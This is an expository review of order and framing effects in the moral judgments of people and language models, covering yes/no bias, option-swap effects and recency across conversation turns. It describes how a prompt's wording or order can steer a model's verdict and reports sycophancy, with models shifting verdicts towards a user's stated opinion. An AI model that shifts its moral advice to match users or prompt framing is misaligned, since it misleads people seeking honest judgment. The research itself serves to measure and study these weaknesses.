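# Framing and order effects as a manipulation risk when AI systems reason about moral questions

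## What order and framing effects are, and when they are errors

An order effect is a change in a judgment that comes only from the order in which someone sees the material. A framing effect is a change that comes only from the wording, while the facts stay the same. Psychologists have found both in human moral judgment, and researchers have more recently found both in large language models. This matters for AI safety because people ask these models moral questions, and whoever writes the prompt chooses the order and wording. If those choices can determine the answer, a person can steer a model without telling it anything false.

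Suppose Dana has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday, and a friend asks her for a lift to a hospital appointment that same morning. One consideration (a reason for or against an action) supports driving her friend, who will otherwise miss the appointment. Another counts against it, because Dana gave her word. Suppose a model reads about the promise first and the appointment second, and answers that Dana should drive her friend. When the same two sentences are swapped, it answers that she should help her brother. Changing only the order has changed the verdict, meaning the moral conclusion the model states. This is a recency effect, because the verdict followed the last consideration both times. If it had followed the first both times, that would be a primacy effect. A framing effect would be a change in the verdict when the order stays the same but the text says that Dana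 "lets her brother down" instead of "changes her plans".

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of text, which includes the instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Any considerations in a prompt therefore appear in some order, whether or not the writer thought about it.

A user can put Dana's case in one message (single-turn) or spread it over several, with a reply to each (multi-turn). *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for how models update their beliefs, describes how the model's intervening replies in the multi-turn version stay in the text it reads next. This allows other influences on its answers. The user may reveal an opinion between messages, and models tend to move their answers towards the user's view, a tendency called sycophancy. A long line of reflection can also reach different conclusions depending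 on the route it takes, even if every route covers the same arguments, which is called path dependence.

### The additive standard

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) that two incompatible moral judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. A diner, by contrast, can order pasta one day and pizza the next without making a mistake. So if both versions of Dana's case really are the same case, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing which. The same instability undermines reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

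The cleanest argument that a reordered case is the same case treats the considerations as independent pieces of evidence about what Dana should do. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematics of belief updating, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which means it adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability that Dana should drive her friend, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), so zero is an even split and a positive number favours the drive. If the log-odds start at zero, and the appointment has a weight of +1.1 and the promise a weight of −0.9 (the numbers are invented), the total is +0.2, or a probability of about 55%. The total is the same whichever consideration comes first, because the order in which numbers are added doesn't change their sum.

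Now suppose the reader has a recency bias and the earlier consideration keeps only 70% of its weight.

| Order | Full weights | Earlier consideration at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, then appointment | −0.9 + 1.1 = +0.2 | −0.63 + 1.1 = +0.47 |
| Appointment, then promise | +1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2 | +0.77 − 0.9 = −0.13 |

The biased reader reaches 62% in one order and 47% in the other, so the verdict flips, but only because the case was close. If the appointment's weight were +3.0, the same bias would give +2.37 or +1.2, both clearly in favour of the drive. A bias of fixed strength can therefore produce a high flip rate (the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two versions) on hard dilemmas and almost no flips on easy ones, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how close the cases were.

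In the table, the mean of the two biased totals is +0.17, slightly smaller than the true +0.2 but on the same side of zero. Presenting material in opposite orders and combining the results is called counterbalancing. It helps estimate the model's stance, which is its underlying view of a case, by averaging over equivalent ways of asking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asked models to pick the morally worse of two situations, showed every pair in both orders for this reason and describes doing so as standard practice. Averaging works this well here because the invented bias discounts whatever comes first by the same proportion. If it discounted promises more than appointments, the average would still be biased against promises.

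Samanta and colleagues tested models on a case where order should not matter, estimating the bias of a coin from a series of flips. If a reasoner starts with no opinion about the bias and sees n heads in t flips, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (1+n)/(2+t). Seven heads in ten flips therefore give 8/12, about 67%, regardless of the order in which they fell. The study used seven older open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their estimates generally moved in the right direction, but the small models adjusted too little and the large ones often adjusted too much. The small models could also give visibly different estimates depending on whether the same flips arrived in one prompt or one per turn.

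Unlike an estimate of a coin's bias, Dana's decision can't be checked against a hidden true value, but the additive form is still a common way to model moral choice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) use it in *Moral Change or Noise?* to model decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The log-odds of choosing patient A are a weighted sum of the differences between the patients, such as years of life gained or number of dependants. This sum doesn't depend on which difference the reader saw first.

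### When order and wording carry information

The additive argument assumes that considerations are independent and that their arrangement tells the reader nothing. Ordinary conversation breaks both assumptions all the time.

People tend to lead with what matters most to them, so if Dana opens with the hospital appointment, a listener who gives it some extra weight may be picking up what she meant to convey. New facts can also defeat old reasons. If Dana's brother has found two other helpers, that fact reduces the weight of the promise rather than adding a fixed weight of its own, so the reasons can no longer simply be added up. That alone doesn't excuse an order effect, because a reader who ends up with all three facts should reach the same verdict whether the helpers came up first or last. Order makes a legitimate difference only where the meaning depends on it, as in "forget what I just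 told you", or where a reader would assume that events happened in the order they are told.

Who tells the story can also matter. If Dana tells it, a reader may wonder whether she has left out that she cancelled on her brother twice before. *BayesBench* has a medical version of this problem. A patient who reports the worst pain ever may be a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or an accurate reporter in a critical state, and a good listener has to work out which. In the benchmark's formal model, the speaker's style is independent of the underlying facts, and the right answer depends on the facts alone. The listener should therefore use style only to interpret the report. Outside a benchmark, that independence is doubtful. People who are more at fault may well defend themselves harder, in which case a defensive tone is weak evidence about the facts.

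Some experimental philosophers had argued that intuitions are unreliable if they shift with the order of thought experiments. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) reply that this argument conflates "genuine ordering effects", which they accept look suspicious, with "updating effects", in which an earlier case changes how a person approaches a later one. They argue that if updating effects were enough reason to distrust a judgment, we would also have to distrust deliberation, testimony, memory and perception. Their claim is only that the presence of updating is no reason for distrust by itself, not that updating is always sound. One of their examples is a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. It is not obvious that she has the same evidence as a child who sees the scowl and then the laugh.

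Even in the formal theory, order can matter when evidence is uncertain. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats evidence as certain. Jeffrey conditionalization, a generalisation that Horne and Livengood also discuss, handles uncertain evidence by letting an experience directly set a new probability for it. Suppose one message leaves a listener 80% confident that the friend's appointment is urgent, and another leaves the listener 40% confident. The listener ends at 40% if the messages arrive in that order, and at 80% if they arrive in reverse. Messages that overwrite earlier confidence in this way do not seem to carry the same evidence in both orders, and messages with fixed weights would presumably add up to the same total either way. Whoever runs the experiment therefore has to show that the pieces keep their weights when their order changes.

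In practice, that means every version must give the model all the material before it reaches a verdict, since otherwise the versions also differ in information. Each consideration must be worded identically and make sense on its own, without a "however" or a pronoun that changes meaning when the sentence moves. If the order of events matters, the text should give dates or times. The prompt should also say that the order of presentation is arbitrary, so that the model has no reason to read emphasis into it. The question, the answer format and the number of turns must also stay the same. Framing is harder to control, because changing the words nearly always changes some implication. At best, an experimenter can state the facts exactly, keep what the narrator knows constant, and check that readers draw the same facts from both versions. If the verdict still changes under these conditions, nothing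 in the case justifies the change.

### The same effects in people

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a version of it on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In this version, an unusual disease threatens 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 on average. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die, and the study also used a parallel story about a nuclear meltdown. On the first story they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the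 "saved" wording. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

Even a framing effect of 40-odd percentage points is open to the sort of objection set out above. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case switching programmes with the wording could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have a decent answer. Each participant went on to a second story with the opposite wording, and answers there shifted towards what the first wording had favoured. If the meaning of the words explained the choices, the wording should have had the same effect in the second story as in the first. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant as exact, but the experts did no better. They accept that there may be some other rational reading.

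Studies of order effects typically use the trolley problem. In Switch, a person diverts a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, the person pushes someone in front of the trolley to save the five. Following earlier work such as *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) presented both cases to 162 participants in random order. Participants found Switch less acceptable after Push than when it came first, by 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Ratings of Push did not change with the order.

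There are two main explanations of this lopsided pattern. One is that the revulsion Push provokes persists and affects how people judge Switch. The other is that Push draws attention to the causal path from the action to the death, and people then notice a similar path in Switch. The path from the lever to the five survivors has no separate counterpart in Push, so seeing Switch first doesn't change how people judge Push. Mihailov and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the victims with teacups, which nobody finds upsetting. When they asked 311 people whether someone should break one cup to save five, order still mattered, so emotion can't be the full explanation. But order now affected judgments of both cases, which the causal explanation didn't predict either, and the researchers call this a puzzle.

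These experiments measure something slightly different from the flip in Dana's case. Participants who rate Switch second have already seen Push, so they have information that those who rate Switch first lack. On Horne and Livengood's account, this may be an updating effect, since someone could reasonably learn from Push that killing one to save five is more troubling than it first appeared. The human trolley results show that earlier material affects later judgments, but they are weaker evidence that the change is a mistake.

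Human judgment can favor the evidence seen first (primacy) or last (recency). *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* describes recent work suggesting that which bias appears depends partly on whether people update their judgment as the evidence comes in or only at the end. Many models diverge from the human pattern, so a bias found in people may not run in the same direction in models.

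Order effects also appear in professional philosophers, despite the "expertise defense", philosophers' suggestion that perhaps only untrained people are susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. In a 2015 experiment, they looked for the conditions most favourable to the experts, but order still affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second.

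Half the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case, and they also had a forced 15-second delay. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, but the order effects did not shrink. Familiarity with the problems, self-declared expertise and a stable prior opinion didn't reduce the effects either. If anything, order affected ethics specialists more. They rated the two trolley cases the same 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and the study made many such comparisons, so it would be unwise to conclude that expertise increases order effects. The 2012 study also found that order changed which general principles philosophers later endorsed, but the later study didn't reproduce this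 for the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that further work has confirmed the order effects on philosophers' judgments of cases.

### The noise floor

Any flip might also be due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give a different verdict when the same prompt is run again. The flip rate across such reruns is the noise floor, and the flip rate after reordering must clearly exceed it to show an order effect.

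People have a noise floor too. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, answers to the same comparison changed about 6 to 20% of the time on average. Changes were more frequent when the patients' advantages pulled in opposite directions, as the log-odds sum predicts. Some of the 6 to 20% could be an order effect, because the researchers reshuffled the patients' features and swapped the patients between left and right to stop people recognising the repeats.

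Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured this more cleanly. They gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, in the same order both times, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint of the scale between "should" and "should not", ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Only about 19% of these reversals came from people who said that they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the cases, and people who reversed once were more likely to reverse again a week later. Some of the movement may be measurement error, such as careless clicking, but that hardly matters for a noise floor, because careless clicks would occur in an order experiment too.

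Current models flip their verdicts 13 to 22% of the time when the arguments for and against trade places, but given these human figures, those rates alone don't show how much of the flipping is due to order. A model's own noise floor could be far lower than the human one, and the only way to find it is to rerun the identical prompts on the same cases. Close cases need the most reruns because they flip most easily for any reason. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that instability in models is also concentrated in cases near the boundary between verdicts.

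The direction of the changes also helps distinguish an order effect from random variation. Suppose 14 verdicts out of 100 change when two arguments swap places. Random variation would explain the changes if seven verdicts move towards the argument that now comes last and seven move away from it. But if thirteen move towards it and only one moves away, the order is causing the shift, and anyone who controls the order can predict which way the verdict will go.

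## The order of answer options and the words yes and no

The form of the answer can change a model's verdict on the same case. Suppose Dana must choose between driving her friend to the hospital and helping her brother move. If a user asks whether she should drive her friend, "no" means she should help her brother, but if the user asks whether she should help her brother, "no" means she should drive her friend. A model that is biased towards answering "no" will therefore give opposite advice depending on which question the user asks.

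Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this lean in most of the models they tested. Their first study gave the models and a representative US sample of 285 people 22 realistic dilemmas: 13 moral dilemmas and nine that set self-interest against the common good. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Newer models have since replaced all four. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing (omission bias) more strongly than people did.

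Omission bias is easy to confuse with a lean towards "no", because "no" often means leaving things as they are. In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the questions so that the same course of action needed a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. The omission bias remained, but most models also leaned towards "no" whatever it meant, so their advice changed with the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. People did not lean towards "no". In a third study, with 491 people, the researchers found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts.

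The researchers also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases come from. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version without fine-tuning and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training introduces the biases, but a comparison within one model family can't show that the same is true of the others.

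### What a "no" can mean

Suppose the prompt is "Do you approve of Dana driving her friend? Answer yes or no", and the model answers "no". That answer is a particular word, the option printed last, and a rejection of what the question proposed. Any of these could explain why the model chose it. Reversing the question changes which action "no" supports, but it doesn't separate the three explanations. Cheung and colleagues could therefore show that the models leaned towards "no", but not why.

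Huang (2026) separates these explanations in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Most of the trials were run in July and August 2026. The study used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang excluded two dilemmas about a vet from the main analysis because they triggered so many refusals. Every trial was a new conversation with a single question.

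Huang first estimated each model's stance from numerical ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. Each model rated how acceptable the two courses of action were, across 24 versions of the question. The average difference between the two ratings is θ, which lies between −1 and +1. In Dana's case, a positive θ means that the model rated the drive as more acceptable on average.

The next prompts required a yes or no answer and independently varied the verb in the question ("approve" or "oppose") and the order of the answer options ("yes or no" or "no or yes"). The table shows how three simple kinds of model would answer.

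| Question about the drive | Answers listed as | Always says "no" | Always picks the first word | Always supports the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes or no | no | yes | yes |
| Approve? | no or yes | no | no | yes |
| Oppose? | yes or no | no | yes | no |
| Oppose? | no or yes | no | no | no |

Because each column is different, the four versions together can distinguish an attachment to position from a real stance. They still can't show whether a model that always says "no" favors the word or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with letters. In some versions A stood for yes and B for no, and in others A stood for no and B for yes. The two letter assignments, two verbs and two printed orders make eight versions. A preference for the word "no" can no longer affect the answer, but a model that tends to reject (or affirm)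 what the question proposes will keep doing so whichever letter it has to use. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

Two formulas summarise a pair of opposite questions. Let p₊ be the probability that the model's answer supports the drive when "yes" supports it, and p₋ the same probability when "no" supports it. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the stance, from −1 (always against the drive) to +1 (always for it), and b measures the lean towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). A model that always supports the drive has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z = 1 and b = 0. A model that always says "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1. Its z is 0 because its answers contain no information about the case, not because it thinks the case is evenly balanced.

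### Two models with opposite problems

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both with reasoning turned off, show why the separation matters. Positive numbers in the table indicate a lean towards "yes" or towards affirming what the question proposed.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Lean in ordinary yes/no questions | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| The same lean, averaged over both printed orders | −0.70 | −0.03 |
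| Verdict attachment, with letters as answers | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias came from the form of the answer options. Its lean of −0.91 means it answered "no" about 95% of the time to questions that should have received opposite answers. Averaging over both printed orders removes the effect of position and leaves a lean of −0.70, so the other −0.21 came from a preference for the word listed last. When the options were letters instead of "yes" and "no", the model no longer tended to reject, but it favoured one of the letters by about 0.40.

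Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, which only reverses the question and compares the answers. But when the answer options were labelled with letters, it gave the affirming answer about 71% of the time. A consistent model would do so half the time across the "approve" and "oppose" versions of the question. Luna's answers often indicated both approval of and opposition to the same action. The same tendency appeared with four other sets of labels.

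Both figures are less certain than they look. Huang's software could read only 81% of Sonnet 4.5's yes/no answers, and only 43% of the matched sets of versions were complete. The letter results for this model come from 11 dilemmas. The direction of its lean is almost certain, but its exact size is not. Luna's answers were nearly all readable, but its +0.42 depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang recast the whole question instead, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the figure fell to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a lean of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes/no questions. For Sonnet 4.5, recasting the question made the ordinary lean slightly worse, at −0.96.

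One could also reasonably object that answering "no" twice isn't a mistake, since someone with no view about Dana's choice could honestly say that they neither approve of the drive nor oppose it. Huang gives three replies. When the models could answer in their own words, they nearly always picked a side. The lean towards "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words, which shouldn't happen if the models were expressing neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also close to undecided on almost every dilemma, had a word lean of only −0.03. I find the label result the most convincing, because that test kept the approve/oppose questions and changed only how the models had to answer.

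Turning on reasoning affected the models differently. Sonnet 4.5's lean moved 0.70 towards zero. As Huang raised Luna's reasoning setting from none to low to high, its ordinary lean barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. The ordinary test would have missed this improvement. At its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly lost its attachment to position but kept its attachment to the word. GPT-5.4-mini went from almost no lean to +0.19, then down to +0.11. The settings are also unreliable. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, so comparing "low" with "off" for this model shows little about the effect of reasoning.

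Chance explains little of this. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Luna 85.6%. Luna changed a substantial share of its answers, but the changes nearly cancelled out. They moved its average stance by only 0.001, far too little to explain a verdict attachment of +0.42.

### Why close cases reveal the bias

As with the recency bias in Dana's case, an average lean depends on how close the dilemmas are. To separate the model's bias from the choice of dilemmas, Huang fits this formula:

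p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The model's stance on the case is θ, and its susceptibility, m, is how much the form of the question shifts that stance. The plus sign applies when "yes" supports the drive and the minus sign when "no" does. The parameter s describes how sharply the model turns a stance into a verdict. When s is small, even a slight preference produces nearly the same answer every time.

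If a model has m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, and its stance on Dana's case is θ = 0.1, a slight preference for the drive, then p₊ = σ(0.4/0.2) = σ(2) and p₋ = σ(−0.2/0.2) = σ(−1). If the friend's appointment were a matter of life and death, θ might be 0.9, which would make p₊ = σ(6) and p₋ = σ(3).

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Lean b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close case) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 (clear case) | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

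The same susceptibility reverses the usual verdict in the close case, where support for the drive falls from 88% to 27%, but has almost no visible effect in the clear case. In this formula, the verdict reverses exactly when θ lies between −m and +m, because the two shifted stances fall on opposite sides of zero only in that range.

A lean near zero can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a bias would have shown, yet its fitted word susceptibility was only −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). That is fairly good evidence of robustness, though it doesn't rule out a modest bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option partly offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the dilemmas could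 reveal little about its susceptibility.

Huang tested the formula by using Claude Haiku 4.5's fitted values to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted average lean from the word was −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32, but assuming the old average would have done better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position, so m and s weren't enough to predict reliably which of these close cases would shift most.

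### Swapping two options

Many moral tests ask a model to choose between two outcomes instead of answering yes or no. In these tests, a preference for an option's label or position can also be mistaken for a moral preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) documented this in older models with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The paper re-examined a study by Takemoto, who had concluded that several models shared human preferences such as saving people over pets.

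The scenarios in Takemoto's data were unbalanced. In comparisons of people with pets, for example, pets fell under Case 1 about three times out of four in the authors' count of preferred instances. A model that always picked the same label would therefore seem to favor one species. Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and found that some apparent preferences disappeared. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of 50,000 scenarios.

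They then varied the prompt without changing the scenarios. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, swapping the order of the two scenarios changed 19% of answers, and swapping only their labels changed 37%. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20%. Trivially changing the separator between parts of the prompt changed 11%, which gives a rough idea of how much of the variation was noise. Only 12.6% of the model's answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt.

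The results also fit the pattern that answers are less consistent in close cases than in clear ones. Oh and Demberg selected scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted a case as flipped if the model's answers to the original, reordered and relettered versions didn't all match. Llama 3.1 70B flipped in 4% of cases when the choice was between people and pets, but in 76% when it was between men and women. Most people would presumably want a model to have no preference between men and women, but a forced choice makes it pick one anyway, and the layout of the prompt then influences which one it picks.

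*Do large language models rank moral values?* extends the problem from single choices to whole rankings. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. The models judged which of two violations was worse, each violating a different one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers used six sets of examples of different severity. A set of choices forms a ranking only if it is transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C.

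Reversing the two options changed the ranking, or changed whether and how the choices violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and example set. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least bad with them reversed. GPT-5.2 was the least affected, with the same results in both orders for three of its six sets. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the model instead of sampling an answer.

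A single reversed pair is enough to change or break a ranking, so 26 out of 30 doesn't mean that 87% of individual choices flipped. If each of the 21 pairs had an independent 10% chance of reversing, about 89% of sets would contain at least one reversal (1 − 0.9²¹). The result is therefore compatible with fairly modest order effects on each choice, although Grok's near-complete reversal was clearly larger. The design also gives the label "1" to whichever option comes first, so it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the position.

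Averaging each model's choices over both orders and all six sets produced neat, very similar rankings for four of the five models. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging over orders can therefore make a model look more settled than it is, though some of the artificial neatness here may come from pooling examples of different severity.

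### When rewording makes a model answer

The wording of a single question can also create a difference between models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. The researchers concluded that reasoning made the model more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

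Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini). The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" In the test of different wordings, GPT-4o answered yes to this prompt only 14% of the time. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time, and the difference between the models almost vanished. GPT-4o had refused or avoided the question in 69% of its answers to the original prompt, and had rarely rejected the sacrifice.

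Some of the difference in answers may come from the meanings of "should" and "permissible", since an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also said yes 100% of the time when the prompt kept "Should I?" and described the scenario in full. It is more plausible for the footbridge version, which corresponds to Push. There, GPT-4o-mini said yes to pushing at most 7% of the time when the question was "Should I?" and 92% when it was about permissibility. The answers alone don't show whether this gap is a framing effect or a real moral distinction. GPT-4o-mini's answers are also imperfect evidence, because it answered "yes" to a trolley prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" as well.

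Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" left GPT-4o's 14% on the trolley problem unchanged, but it affected the reasoning models' responses to the footbridge problem. Refusals by o3-mini fell from 86% to 52%, and its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. An analysis that discarded refusals would miss most of this change. The difference between reasoning and other models was also more robust on the footbridge problem. With a full description, o3-mini answered yes 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did.

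Answers to the same prompt can also shift between days. GPT-4o's yes rate on the original trolley prompt was 30% on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, with the same model version and settings. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but can't confirm it. Answers were stable within each session, so rerunning a prompt a few times on one day would not have revealed the shift. Researchers need to run versions of a question side by side, or they can mistake a change in the service for an effect of the wording.

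### Letting the model answer in its own words

One way to avoid any effects from the words, letters and positions of answer options is to remove the options. Huang asked models to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, then had separate models classify each answer. Both families of classifying models found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, even though the models answering could have avoided making one.

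The two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer made a choice at all, not which choice it made. A classifier with its own order bias would have moved the problem from the answers to the scoring, but swapping the order of the classifiers' options changed none of 2,257 clear classifications. Across the dilemmas, the median correlation between the resulting verdicts and the numerical ratings was 0.87.

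The agreement between classifiers shows only that the answers were clear. The answers could still be morally unsound, or change if the case were described differently. Free text removes the influence of the answer options, but the case description still presents its considerations in some order. If that order changes the verdict, the model will state the changed verdict just as clearly.

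## The order in which arguments for and against are given

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about moral dilemmas. In each one, a user describes a dilemma, gives one consideration for an action and one against it, and asks a model what to do. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran every dilemma with the two considerations in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average, verdicts moved towards whichever consideration came last, but only when the two came in separate messages.

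### How the conversations worked

The 200 dilemmas come from *MOREBENCH* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing how models reason. Half of the 200 are everyday problems, and half involve an AI agent that has to make a risky decision. In one everyday case, the user is buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget and notices that the cheap goods in a dollar store come from sweatshops. The consideration for buying them is that the event will have what it needs, and the one against is that the money supports unethical labour practices.

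Reasonable people could disagree about these cases. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the *MOREBENCH* scenarios, the two sets scored almost the same on the benchmark's criteria (0.53 and 0.55). Even a small bias can reverse a close case, so the flip rates are probably higher here than for most requests for advice.

In the single-turn version, the user's first message contains the scenario, the question and both considerations. In the multi-turn version, the first message contains the scenario, the question and only one consideration, and the user adds the other after the model replies. Both versions end with the user asking "So what do I do?", and the model's answer is the final verdict. The model therefore replies more than once even in the single-turn version, but it has both considerations before its first reply. In the multi-turn version of Dana's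 case, the model would first advise her knowing only about the promise or only about the hospital appointment.

Tennant and colleagues also varied whether the user stated an opinion (none, for or against) and whether the user later added a relevant new fact, an irrelevant remark or nothing. Some versions put the fact or remark in capital letters, which made no difference to the verdicts. Two orders, two lengths, three user views and five options for the later addition make 60 versions of each dilemma, or 12,000 conversations per model. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all with default reasoning settings.

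The models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each reply on a nine-step scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to +1 (definitely do it). A score of 0 means balanced advice of the form "if this, do it; if that, don't". A reply that recommends part of the action, such as reporting a problem privately but not publicly, scores 0.25. Two people checked a sample of 50 questions per model. Gemini's rating matched the human one exactly 86% of the time, while the two people matched each other 94% of the time.

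Using one of the tested models as the judge could bias comparisons between models, because it might rate replies from its own family differently. This is less of a worry for the order effect, because the judge would have to rate equivalent replies from the same model differently depending on the order of the conversation, and its prompt contained only the scenario, the proposed action and the reply.

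### Recency in separate messages

The researchers estimated the order effect with a regression on the nine-step scores. The regression gives the change in the log-odds that a reply scores above any given point on the scale. A shift of 0.5 would raise a 50% chance of scoring above that point to about 62%. In the table's two order columns, a positive number means that scores moved towards the later consideration, while in the last column it means that they moved towards the user's opinion.

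| Model | Order, one message | Order, separate messages | User for the action rather than against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

All four models showed an average order effect distinguishable from zero when the considerations came in separate messages, but none did when both came in one message. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other doesn't prove that the conditions differ, so the researchers also tested the difference directly. Allowing the order effect to vary with the number of messages made the regression fit the data much better (χ² = 118.85 with one degree of freedom, p < 0.001).

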